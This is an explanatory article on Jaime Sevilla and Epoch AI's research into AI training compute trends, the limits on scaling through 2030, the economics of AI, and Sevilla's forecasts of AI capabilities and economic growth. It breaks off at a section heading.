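# Jaime Sevilla and Epoch AI on compute trends, scaling and AI forecasting

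## Who is Jaime Sevilla, and what did he find about the growth of AI training compute?

Jaime Sevilla is a Spanish researcher who studies how fast artificial intelligence is advancing and why. He co-founded Epoch AI, a research organisation that since 2022 has tracked the resources used to build AI systems, especially computing power, and extended those trends into forecasts. His best-known finding, made with colleagues, is that the computation used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to five-fold a year since about 2010. His later forecasts build on that estimate, so its method and weaknesses matter.

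Sevilla grew up in Torrejón de Ardoz, an industrial suburb of Madrid, and took a double degree in mathematics and computer engineering at Madrid's Complutense University. Henshall (2024), in *The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, traces Epoch AI back to a talk on rationality and AI that Sevilla gave at his old high school in his first year at university. Pablo Villalobos, then a pupil there, was in the audience. In 2020 Sevilla started a PhD at the University of Aberdeen; his *cv* gives the subject as explaining Bayesian networks, which link uncertain facts by probabilities. While Covid restrictions kept him at home, he noticed that nobody was systematically tracking trends in machine learning. He and Villalobos began to spend their spare time reading old papers and noting how much computation and data each important model had needed.

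The work became too much for two people, so Sevilla paused his PhD and put out a call for volunteers. The group published its first big result in February 2022. At a retreat that April, they decided to become an organisation with philanthropic funding, and chose the name Epoch with the help of a Twitter poll. Policymakers have since used its database when setting compute thresholds for AI rules. Sevilla was Epoch's director for the first years, and Epoch AI's *Jaime Sevilla* page now lists him as co-founder and chief executive.

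### How to estimate training compute

The unit in all of this work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The totals are so large that researchers usually compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. They often express growth as a doubling time, the time a steadily growing quantity takes to double. A doubling time of T months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year, so a quantity that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year.

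Developers sometimes publish the total. When they don't, Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide describes two main ways to work it out. One is to count the operations. During training, a language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Each token passes forward through the network, which costs about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) for every parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. A backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

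training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a good test because Meta disclosed so much about it. Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, reported 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

and 3.8 × 10²⁵ is also the total that Meta itself published.

The other way starts from the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, by the chip's peak speed, and by the utilisation, which is the share of that peak the chips really achieve. Epoch AI puts the Llama run at 16,000 H100 chips for 72 days. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and NVIDIA gives its peak as 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format Meta used. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43%, depending on the stage of training. Taking 40%:

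16,000 × 72 days × 86,400 seconds × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The agreement is close, though a little less impressive than it looks. Engineers calculate utilisation by dividing the model's operation count by the number of operations the chips could have done in the same time, so the 40% already depends on the operation count. The match therefore confirms only the number of chips and the length of the run. Some of it is also due to lucky rounding, since Meta used only about 8,000 chips for one stage and lost up to a tenth of the time to interruptions.

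For most models, nobody outside the company knows the utilisation, and estimates have varied. In a January 2022 guide, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommended assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for everything else. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the group's first paper, says in a footnote that they often assumed 10%. Epoch AI now assumes 30% to 50% for large runs. This uncertainty is the main reason it prefers to count operations when it can.

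Leading developers have become much more secretive since then, and for some models there is too little information to use either method. Sevilla described one such case to the podcast host Daniel Filan (2024), in *37 - Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. Google did not publish the total training compute for Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, so the team guessed how many chips Google had available and how long it had run them. They also made a separate estimate from the compute that other models had needed to reach similar benchmark scores. Both estimates came to roughly 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Sevilla thought could still be off by a factor of five. Epoch AI now labels its estimates as confident, likely or speculative, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is labelled speculative because it relies on second-hand reports.

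The compute totals cover only the final training run, because developers rarely report failed attempts and smaller experiments. Epoch AI also dates each model by its public release, and Sevilla told Filan that unreleased models could be two or even four times larger than the ones on the chart.

### The three eras

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) came out of the volunteer project and covers 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 to 2022. To qualify, a system normally needed more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, a significant advance on the best previous results, or deployment somewhere notable. Systems from 2020 onwards were too new to have gathered citations, so the authors used their own judgement.

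They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute against publication date, a log-linear regression:

log₁₀(compute) = a + b × year

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line, and its slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year. To get intervals, they refitted the lines on 1,000 random resamples of the data, each time multiplying every estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates. They left out five systems with unusually low compute. For models from late 2015 onward, they separated "large-scale" models, such as the Go program AlphaGo, from "regular-scale" ones.

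| Period | Systems fitted | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | 19, all models | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | about 1.5× |
| 2010 to 2022 | 72, regular-scale | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | about 4.3× |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | 16, large-scale | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | about 2.3× |

Sevilla and his co-authors named these the Pre Deep Learning Era, the Deep Learning Era and the Large-Scale Era. Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers, the approach behind nearly all of today's AI. Before it took off, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. We would expect this pace if researchers' budgets stayed about flat and they bought better computers as these came along. After 2010, compute grew far too fast for better computers alone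 to explain.

The break around 2010 looks arithmetically solid to me, because the shift from 1.5× to more than 4× a year is well outside the intervals, and moving the start of the era to 2012 barely changes the slope.

The paper also put the doubling time for regular-scale models from 2012 in a narrower interval of 4.9 to 6.7 months. Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown about ten-billion-fold since 2010.

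### Why earlier studies disagreed

Two earlier analyses disagreed about how fast training compute was growing. In OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez looked at 15 systems from 2012 to 2018 and found that compute doubled every 3.4 months, or grew more than elevenfold a year. Alex Lyzhov (2021) added seven later models and argued that growth had stalled, with compute taking more than two years to double. The largest training run of 2020, for OpenAI's language model GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017, for AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself.

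Sevilla and colleagues attributed both results to short samples and to mixing ordinary systems with a few enormous ones. AlphaGo Zero, for example, used far more training compute than its contemporaries. An outlier like that makes the trend look steeper if it falls near the end of a short series, and makes later growth look flat if it is the starting point of a comparison.

They checked this on their own data. From September 2012 to December 2017, training compute across all 31 systems doubled every 3.7 months, close to the OpenAI figure. Without the large-scale models, the doubling time was 4.5 months. The difference is modest, and the intervals overlap heavily (2.8 to 6.2 months against 3.2 to 7.8). They accepted that a single trend which slowed after 2017 could also explain the numbers. They preferred two trends because these fitted the later data better and because they thought companies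 had abruptly raised spending on flagship projects.

### Was there really a Large-Scale Era?

The selection of large-scale models is the weakest part of the paper. The authors picked these models by looking at the chart, and only afterwards found a statistical cutoff that reproduced their choice, which was 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of systems published within two years of each one. The headline fit uses 16 of these models. Another fit in the same paper uses 19, and its interval for the doubling time is 7.9 to 25.6 months, equivalent to growth of between about 1.4× and 2.9× a year. The authors also named 13 systems that could reasonably be classified either way, which is a lot for a group of fewer than 20.

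They tested other cutoffs. Lowering the cutoff to 0.54 standard deviations enlarged the group to 32 models and lengthened the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the slope doesn't depend much on the exact cutoff. But this can't establish that there were two kinds of system, since the top slice of any widely scattered set of points will form its own band.

Another check in the appendix weakens the evidence for a slowdown. Among systems that set a new compute record, growth after 2015 was about as fast as before once Sevilla and his co-authors left out two game-playing programs, AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master, which accounted for much of the apparent slowdown. They wrote that "we are not confident in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale models", and Epoch AI called the three eras "one of the more speculative contributions" of the paper. It seems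 fair to treat the Large-Scale Era as a label for a few very expensive projects.

### From 2.3× to 5× a year

In May 2024 Sevilla and his colleague Edu Roldán published Epoch AI's replacement, *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*. They had 333 compute estimates for models released since 2010, up from 98. They also dropped the old cutoff and defined a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

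On the enlarged data from 2010 to 2024, compute grew 3.7× a year under the old definition and 5.3× under the new one. The rate is almost the same whether the list has five models or twenty. Growth slowed around 2018 to about 4.2× a year, but the recent rate falls to 3.3× if the AlphaGo programs stay in the data. The "4-5×" in the title is therefore a judgement based on several defensible fits, and Sevilla and Roldán presented it that way. They found similar rates for notable models overall (4.1×) and for the largest language models since mid-2020 (5.0×).

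Sevilla and Roldán also checked the rate against known models. GPT-3, which appeared in May 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At 4× to 5× a year, the largest model should have reached between 1 and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 appeared, and between 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ by that December, when Gemini Ultra did. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ and Gemini Ultra 5 × 10²⁵. Both models were in the data used to calculate the rate, which weakens the test. Using only data from before GPT-3, Sevilla and Roldán would have had to choose between 3× and 7× a year.

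Extending the 2022 paper's Large-Scale Era trend of 2.3× a year gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-4 and 6 × 10²⁴ for Gemini Ultra, which is too low by factors of roughly six and nine. Even at 3.0× a year, the top of the interval, both figures are too low by a factor of three or more. The compute estimates for these models are uncertain, but anyone who had extended the large-scale trend in 2022 would probably have badly underestimated the compute used to train later models. The regular-scale trend, at 4.3× a year, was closer to the actual growth rate.

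Sevilla and Roldán recommended 4-5× a year as the starting point for expectations about future growth, and later that year Epoch AI used a rate of about 4× to project training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models at the upper end of that range, at 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×). That is a doubling every 5.2 months, and the trend among the top five models has risen about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run. The sample has changed again, though, and covers only language models, while the 2022 paper also included vision systems, game players and much else.

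### What drives the growth

Training compute has grown mostly because companies have spent more on it. Sevilla told Filan that the computing power a dollar buys had improved by about 35% a year, which is only around a fifth of the growth in compute when both are measured in orders of magnitude. Longer training runs and less precise number formats, which let chips work faster, also contributed, and higher spending accounted for the rest. Epoch AI's current figures are similar. Training costs are rising 3.5× a year and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49× a year since 2023, which together imply that compute is growing a little over 5× a year. Among the ten largest models, Epoch AI attributes about 40% of the growth to the use of more chips.

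It is less clear why all this spending produces such a straight line. Sevilla said the question kept him awake at night, and he offered Filan only guesses. One is that companies scale up in steps because a very large run can go badly wrong, and they learn from each step how to manage the next. Another is that better methods and chips keep making a given result cheaper, so a company that jumps far ahead of the trend pays much more than it would if it waited a little.

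## Can AI scaling continue through 2030?

In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published on 20 August 2024, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined whether the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. The largest runs at the time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six more years of growth at that rate would bring them to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The team concluded that a run of this size would likely be feasible by 2030. Its compute would exceed GPT-4's by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

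"Feasible" here means only that one developer could get enough electricity, chips and data, and finish the training run in a reasonable time. The chips and buildings would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Sevilla and his co-authors left open whether anyone would pay.

| Constraint | What sets the limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Electricity for one company's US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
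| Chips | Packaging and high-bandwidth memory | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | Supply of text, images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Unavoidable delays between steps | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is a central estimate and could be too high, since the low ends of the estimates for power, chips and data all fall below it.

### Power

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. An H100 draws up to 700 watts by itself, and about 1,700 watts including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. The cluster therefore needed about 27 megawatts.

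A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but it shouldn't need 5,000 times the power. Sevilla and colleagues expected chips to do about four times as much computation per watt by 2030, in line with past gains of 1.28× a year. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double that again. They also expected runs to last three times as long, or about 216 days instead of 72. This saves no energy, but it spreads the same energy over more days. Multiplying the three gives 4 × 2 × 3 = 24, and so:

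5,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 208

208 × 27 megawatts ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

They rounded this to 6 gigawatts (GW). For comparison, US data centres together drew about 20 GW on average in 2024.

A single campus might supply 1 to 5 GW by 2030, so the training run would probably have to draw power from several sites. To estimate how much power one company could gather across the US, Sevilla and his co-authors assumed that total data centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Ordinary computing would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. They guessed that the largest company would hold a third of that and could put 80% of its share into one run, or 8 GW.

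That is enough, but the 30 GW is the difference between two large numbers, so it is very sensitive to the growth rate. If total capacity grew by 10% a year, which is within their range, only about 11 GW would be left for AI and about 3 GW for the largest run.

Epoch AI expected power to limit scaling first because the grid is slow to expand. Companies can build gas or solar plants in under two years, but new transmission lines take about ten, and the average wait to connect a new plant to the US grid had reached five years. Money is less of a problem, since Epoch expected the power supply for a training run in 2030 to cost about 40% as much as the chips.

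### Chips, data and the latency wall

The next constraint is the supply of chips. A 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents, meaning chips with the combined computing power of that many H100s. In 2024, the main bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and packaging, the step in which TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, joins the memory to the processor. Making the processors themselves was less of a constraint, since the 2 million H100s expected that year would use only about 5% of TSMC's relevant capacity. Packaging plants need complex equipment and specially trained staff, and memory makers had nearly sold out until 2026.

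Sevilla and colleagues projected that chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year. On their median projection, one developer could use about 100 million H100-equivalents in a single training run, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. They thought chip production would be harder to expand than power supply, because far fewer companies are able to expand it.

For data, they used the Chinchilla rule, which says that a model makes the best use of compute when it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Combined with the usual six operations per parameter per token, this gives:

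training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

They estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times the largest known training set. By this formula, that is enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than half the target. Images and video might add the equivalent of 400 trillion tokens, which would just about close the gap. But that figure counts each picture or second of video as 22 tokens, and their estimates of this number ranged from 2 to 290. Since compute rises with the square of the data, a 50-fold uncertainty about tokens becomes a 2,500-fold uncertainty about compute. They left out synthetic data, which AI models generate, although they thought it could greatly increase the supply while roughly doubling the compute needed.

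The latency wall is a limit on how fast a model can be trained. Training processes data in batches and updates the model's parameters after each one, so every batch has to wait for the one before. Within a batch, the calculation passes through the network's layers in order, forwards and then backwards, and at each layer the chips need time to exchange results. Adding more chips doesn't remove these delays. Larger batches reduce the number of updates needed, but beyond a "critical batch size" the extra data brings little benefit.

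A nine-month training run with batches of 60 million tokens and a delay of 400 microseconds per layer could use at most about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. This limit is 35 times the 2030 target, so latency will not constrain training until a later decade unless the other limits change substantially.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the case for a slowdown

All of this matters only if larger training runs remain worthwhile, and two OpenAI models cast doubt on that in 2025. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. But Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

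The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, checked whether GPT-4.5 had really fallen short. Meta had released eight Llama 3 models of very different sizes within eight months, which made it possible to estimate how much benchmark scores rise with pretraining compute alone. GPT-4.5 scored at least as high as this relationship predicted. The evidence is weak because the relationship comes from one family of models from another company, but it suggests that pretraining still worked and that other ways of improving models had become cheaper.

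GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. In Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Sevilla and three colleagues attribute this to post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a pretrained model. Most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In their example, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could match one that had cost $202 million. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and its competitors were catching up.

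Sevilla and his co-authors expected this saving to be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up within eight months, and further growth would then raise total training compute. They predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5 and that growth would return to its old trend, "though perhaps not for long". OpenAI has since released models in the GPT-6 series, but the largest training run known to Epoch AI is still xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, so the prediction remains unconfirmed.

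In a podcast recorded with Sevilla in September 2025, Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data and trends, gave a different reason to expect slower growth. Edelman argued that growth would drop below 5× a year within two years, and probably already had. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs account for about a third of the scaling since 2018. Edelman doubted that runs would go much beyond three to six months, because companies that start later can use better chips and methods, and because companies want to release products quickly. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would be about 2.5× to 3× a year.

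Sevilla objected that companies were building giant clusters to train giant models. Edelman replied that xAI had trained Grok 3 on about 80,000 chips when its cluster held between 100,000 and 200,000, and that Grok 4 had added less compute than Grok 3 had used. Sevilla said this "moves me a bit in your direction".

The lower rate reduces the 2030 projection less than one might expect. Growth of 2.5× to 3× a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025 leads to between 8 × 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030. The podcast's forecast was about 10²⁹. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, commissioned by Google DeepMind and published the same month as the podcast, gives the same figure, which is half the 2024 one. It says that power is unlikely to hold back scaling before 2028 and that public text will last until at least 2027. The full version, *AI in 2030*, lists investor sentiment,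 tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research among the most credible reasons for a departure from the trend.

A more pessimistic essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly starting between 2027 and 2029, and that natural text will run out at around the same time. This is compatible with a very large training run around 2030, but it would mean that the trend would not last much longer.

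### Splitting a run across many sites

If no single place can supply enough power, a company can split a training run across several sites. In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (October 2025), Sevilla and Anton Troynikov imagined building data centres next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometre fibre-optic network would join the data centres into a 10-gigawatt cluster. Each site would hold a copy of the model and process its share of each batch of training data. The sites would then pool their results and update all the copies before starting the next batch.

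This only works if the pooling is fast. For a model with 72 trillion parameters, the sites would take about 4.8 seconds to process a batch and a little over 0.2 seconds to exchange results, which would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of building the data centres. OpenAI has already had to do something similar on a smaller scale. Its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, said that no single cluster had enough compute for that model.

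Sevilla and Troynikov's example also provides a check on the 6 GW estimate from 2024. With 2025 hardware, their 10 GW cluster could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, or about 1.1 × 10²⁹ in 216 days, so a 216-day run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 18 GW. The 2024 estimate is a third of that, mainly because it assumes that chips will keep getting more efficient until 2030, and partly because it assumes that developers will use them more fully.

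Sevilla and Troynikov still expected companies to prefer large campuses where enough power was available, because a single site is simpler to run, but they thought power was unlikely to slow scaling much. In December 2025, four of Sevilla's colleagues went further in another Epoch AI article, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. This is a clear shift from 2024, when power seemed the constraint most likely to limit scaling first.

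Training over the ordinary internet, on computers that belong to many different people, is a much less likely route to frontier-scale models. Sevilla reviewed this approach in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Home connections are far too slow to synchronise after every batch, so developers let each computer work through as many as 500 batches on its own first. This reduces performance somewhat, and the reduction grows with the number of computers. The largest such runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models. Their compute was growing about 20-fold a year, fast enough to catch up in five and a half years if both they and the largest models kept growing at their current rates. But after comparing these projects with Bitcoin and with Folding@home, a volunteer network for simulating proteins, Sevilla concluded that they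 were unlikely to gather enough computers to reach the frontier this decade.

### Data centres and chips since 2024

Data centres have been built at close to the pace the projection requires. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre held 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 760,000 in May 2026, which is a doubling about every seven months. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, projected at 1.1 million from July, as the world's largest in November 2026. If the trend continued, a single site would hold the necessary 20 million around the start of 2029. Current plans are a little behind that trend. Meta's Hyperion is due to have 3.7 million at the start of 2028, when the trend would give more than 5 million.

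Chip supply is also growing within the range that Sevilla and colleagues projected. They assumed that production would grow by 1.3× to 2× a year and that new chips would get 1.44× faster each year, so total computing power would grow by 1.9× to 2.9× a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the actual growth in computing power sold at about 2.5× a year since 2024.

"Can AI scaling continue through 2030?" assumed that a single training run could use about 26% of the world's AI chips, which now looks generous. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using only 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute for all purposes, by Epoch AI's estimate. In August 2025 Epoch AI also found that AI power demand was split about equally between training, experiments and inference, which means running finished models for users. If OpenAI kept its share and gave a third of it to one run of the size projected for 2030, the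 world would need 400 to 600 million H100-equivalents, up from about 16 million in December 2025. To reach that by the end of 2029, the supply would have to grow 2.2× to 2.5× a year. At the current pace there would be only just enough chips, unless the leading companies took a larger share.

### Who pays for it

In 2024, Sevilla and colleagues set aside the question of whether companies would pay for continued scaling, which has since become more pressing. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated OpenAI's revenue and costs while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, for a gross margin of roughly 30%. Staff, marketing and administration used up most of the gross profit. In the four months before the launch, OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development,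 more than twice the gross profit that followed. GPT-5 lost its lead too quickly to earn that back. Sevilla and his coauthors didn't think this made it a bad investment, since the research also helps later models. But the shortfall does mean that larger training runs depend on investors who expect much higher revenue in the future.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Sevilla, estimated that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size was growing 3.4× a year. The demand figures are crude, because they mix small models with large ones and small models keep improving. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* described a similar shortage at TSMC, which planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 while customers still asked for more chips. A shortage could help or hinder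 training, because it raises the price developers can charge for their models but also makes every chip they hold back for training more expensive.

Companies have so far kept funding AI scaling. By June 2026, capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, in line with an earlier projection, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with its compute spending growing about fourfold a year. But the page also shows that, as of June, capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. In August, Epoch AI's Campbell Hutcheson looked at Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate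 obstacle.

If investors pulled back, the effect would be delayed, because the largest data centres take a little under two years to build. A shortage of money at the end of 2026 would mostly affect sites due from late 2028 onwards. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need those sites.

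## What does Sevilla expect AI to do, and when?

Sevilla thinks AI will most likely be able to do every cognitive task a person can by about 2034, though he thinks it could easily take ten years longer. He gave this forecast in September 2025, in the podcast with Yafah Edelman, and events in 2026 have already made parts of it outdated.

### How he forecasts

Most of his forecasts extend a measured trend, such as the growth of training compute, until he finds an obstacle to it. He uses a different method to combine several people's probabilities into one. In 2021, on the Effective Altruism Forum, he recommended taking the geometric mean of their odds, where the odds of an event are its probability p divided by 1 − p.

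Suppose one forecaster says 10% and another says 50%. Their odds are 1/9 and 1, so:

pooled odds = √(1/9 × 1) = 1/3

pooled probability = (1/3) ÷ (1 + 1/3) = 25%

The plain average is 30%. The gap is much wider for extreme forecasts. If two forecasters say 10% and 1%, the average is 5.5% and Sevilla's method gives 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.01%, the average only falls to 5.0%, but Sevilla's method gives 0.3%. He prefers this because a very confident forecaster may know something. In *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts*, he adds that the method had beaten both the plain average and the median in the two large tests he knew of.

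A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the plain average. If one of two experts is right and you have no idea which, you should give each a 50% chance of being right, which produces the plain average. The choice matters most for rare disasters, where Sevilla's method lets one confident sceptic almost cancel out another expert's warning. Sevilla partly agrees. He recommends the plain average for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as AI timelines that each assume a different route to advanced AI. He also thinks the weight given to each forecaster matters much more than the formula.

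The 2034 date was a personal judgement and was not based on any of this. Sevilla said he had done "a little bit of thinking on this, not much".

### The forecast to 2040

Sevilla and Edelman described what they thought was the most likely course of events if nothing interfered with current trends.

| By | AI | Economy |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | A training run of about 10²⁹ FLOP; AI has done most of the work on one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with people steering it | AI revenue of several hundred billion dollars a year; US growth up from about 2% to 4% a year |
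| 2034 or 2035 | AI can do all cognitive tasks as cheaply as people | Growth of about 10% a year |
| 2038 to 2040 | Robots in the hundreds of millions or more, able to do nearly all physical work | Growth too fast for their models to describe |

The famous problem and the growth figures came from Sevilla. Edelman put full cognitive automation at 2035, with a 90% interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. They disagreed about programming. Edelman would not be surprised if people had stopped writing code by 2030, while Sevilla expected AI to write most code and engineers to keep reviewing it.

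Sevilla's 2034 is a mode, the date he considers most likely. His median, the date by which he gives AI an even chance of reaching that milestone, is "potentially a decade later", because he sees more ways for progress to slow down than to speed up. Quoting 2034 as his central forecast therefore makes him sound much more bullish than he is.

Sevilla based the 2034 date on compute. He took a 10²⁹ FLOP training run to be 1,000 times larger than the runs of 2025, and compared that jump to the roughly 10,000-fold one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected this to leave some harder tasks undone, perhaps including fine motor control and keeping track of a strategic situation. Those might need a further jump half as big, or about 100 times more compute, which he thought developers could reach by 2034.

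A 10²⁹ FLOP run would be only 200 times larger than Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A further 100-fold increase in four years looks optimistic, because it would require growth of 3.2× a year. That is faster than the 2.5× to 3× that Edelman expected before 2030, and both Edelman and Sevilla thought growth would slow after that. At 2× a year, the increase would take until 2037. It would also bring the largest run to 10³¹ FLOP, slightly above the 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP that Sevilla's team had calculated as the latency limit for a nine-month run.

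### Can scaling produce general AI?

A year earlier, Sevilla had been much vaguer. He told Filan on the podcast AXRP that AI able to work alongside people in the economy might need anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10³⁶ FLOP, with each order of magnitude about equally likely. Models had nearly reached the bottom of this range and clearly weren't good enough. For the top of the range, the researcher Ajeya Cotra had estimated that rerunning the evolution of the human species would take about 10⁴⁰ FLOP, and Sevilla thought developers could manage with less.

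Combining this range with the podcast's compute forecasts gives a 30% chance by 2030, when the largest training run would have covered three of the ten orders of magnitude, and a 50% chance by 2034. His stated median is much later, presumably because compute may grow more slowly than forecast and other obstacles may cause delays.

Filan pointed out that public text would support a run of only about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, near the bottom of the range. Sevilla replied that developers would find more data once they needed it. OpenAI's models were already producing around 100 billion tokens a day, and ten years of that would roughly match the text on the indexed web. Training on this output can make later models worse, a problem called model collapse. But in mathematics and programming, developers can check the answers and train only on the correct ones.

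Developers have since used checkable answers heavily, though mainly to reward models for solving problems. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours gives this as a main reason AI has improved so quickly at coding.

### From automated tasks to economic growth

Sevilla's rule of thumb is that automating 1% of people's tasks in a year adds about one percentage point to that year's growth. If AI takes over 1% of the work, the people who did it can move to the other 99%, which then gets about 1% more labour. Output rises by about as much, provided that these people are equally productive in their new jobs and have the equipment they need. The gain happens only once, so growth falls back unless AI takes over more tasks the following year. Edelman was less sure of the rule and thought the share of tasks needed to add one point of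 growth could be much higher.

Under this rule, 10% growth would be hard to sustain. Epoch AI had estimated that Americans spend about 30% of their working time on tasks they could do entirely remotely, which AI could take over without robots. Sevilla suggested that automating these tasks over a decade might raise growth to 10% a year. By his rule, it would add only three percentage points to annual growth, bringing it to about 5%. Going from 2% to 10% takes eight extra points, so AI would have to take over all the remote work in about four years, leaving none to automate after that.

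Growth could last longer if AI also increased the amount of work done. Edelman thought AI might supply 1,000 times as much labour for research. Sevilla expected less from the extra labour. He guessed that replacing all humans with copies of the mathematician John von Neumann might make the world move twice as fast, but not 100 times as fast.

His figure of 4% growth for 2030 would also require more than he suggested. The US economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so two extra points of growth mean about $600 billion of extra output. If AI revenue doubled from $300 billion to $600 billion, the increase would supply at most half of that. The rest would have to come from building data centres, or from customers gaining much more from AI than they pay for it.

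Sevilla thought robots would be the main constraint on growth well above 10%. At $100,000 each, $10 trillion would buy 100 million of them, and in 2025 even a humanoid robot that was worse than a person cost at least $100,000. The podcast wrongly puts world car production at 100,000 a year, which makes manufacturing the robots sound harder than it is. Factories make tens of millions of cars a year, so production on the necessary scale has a precedent.

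### GATE

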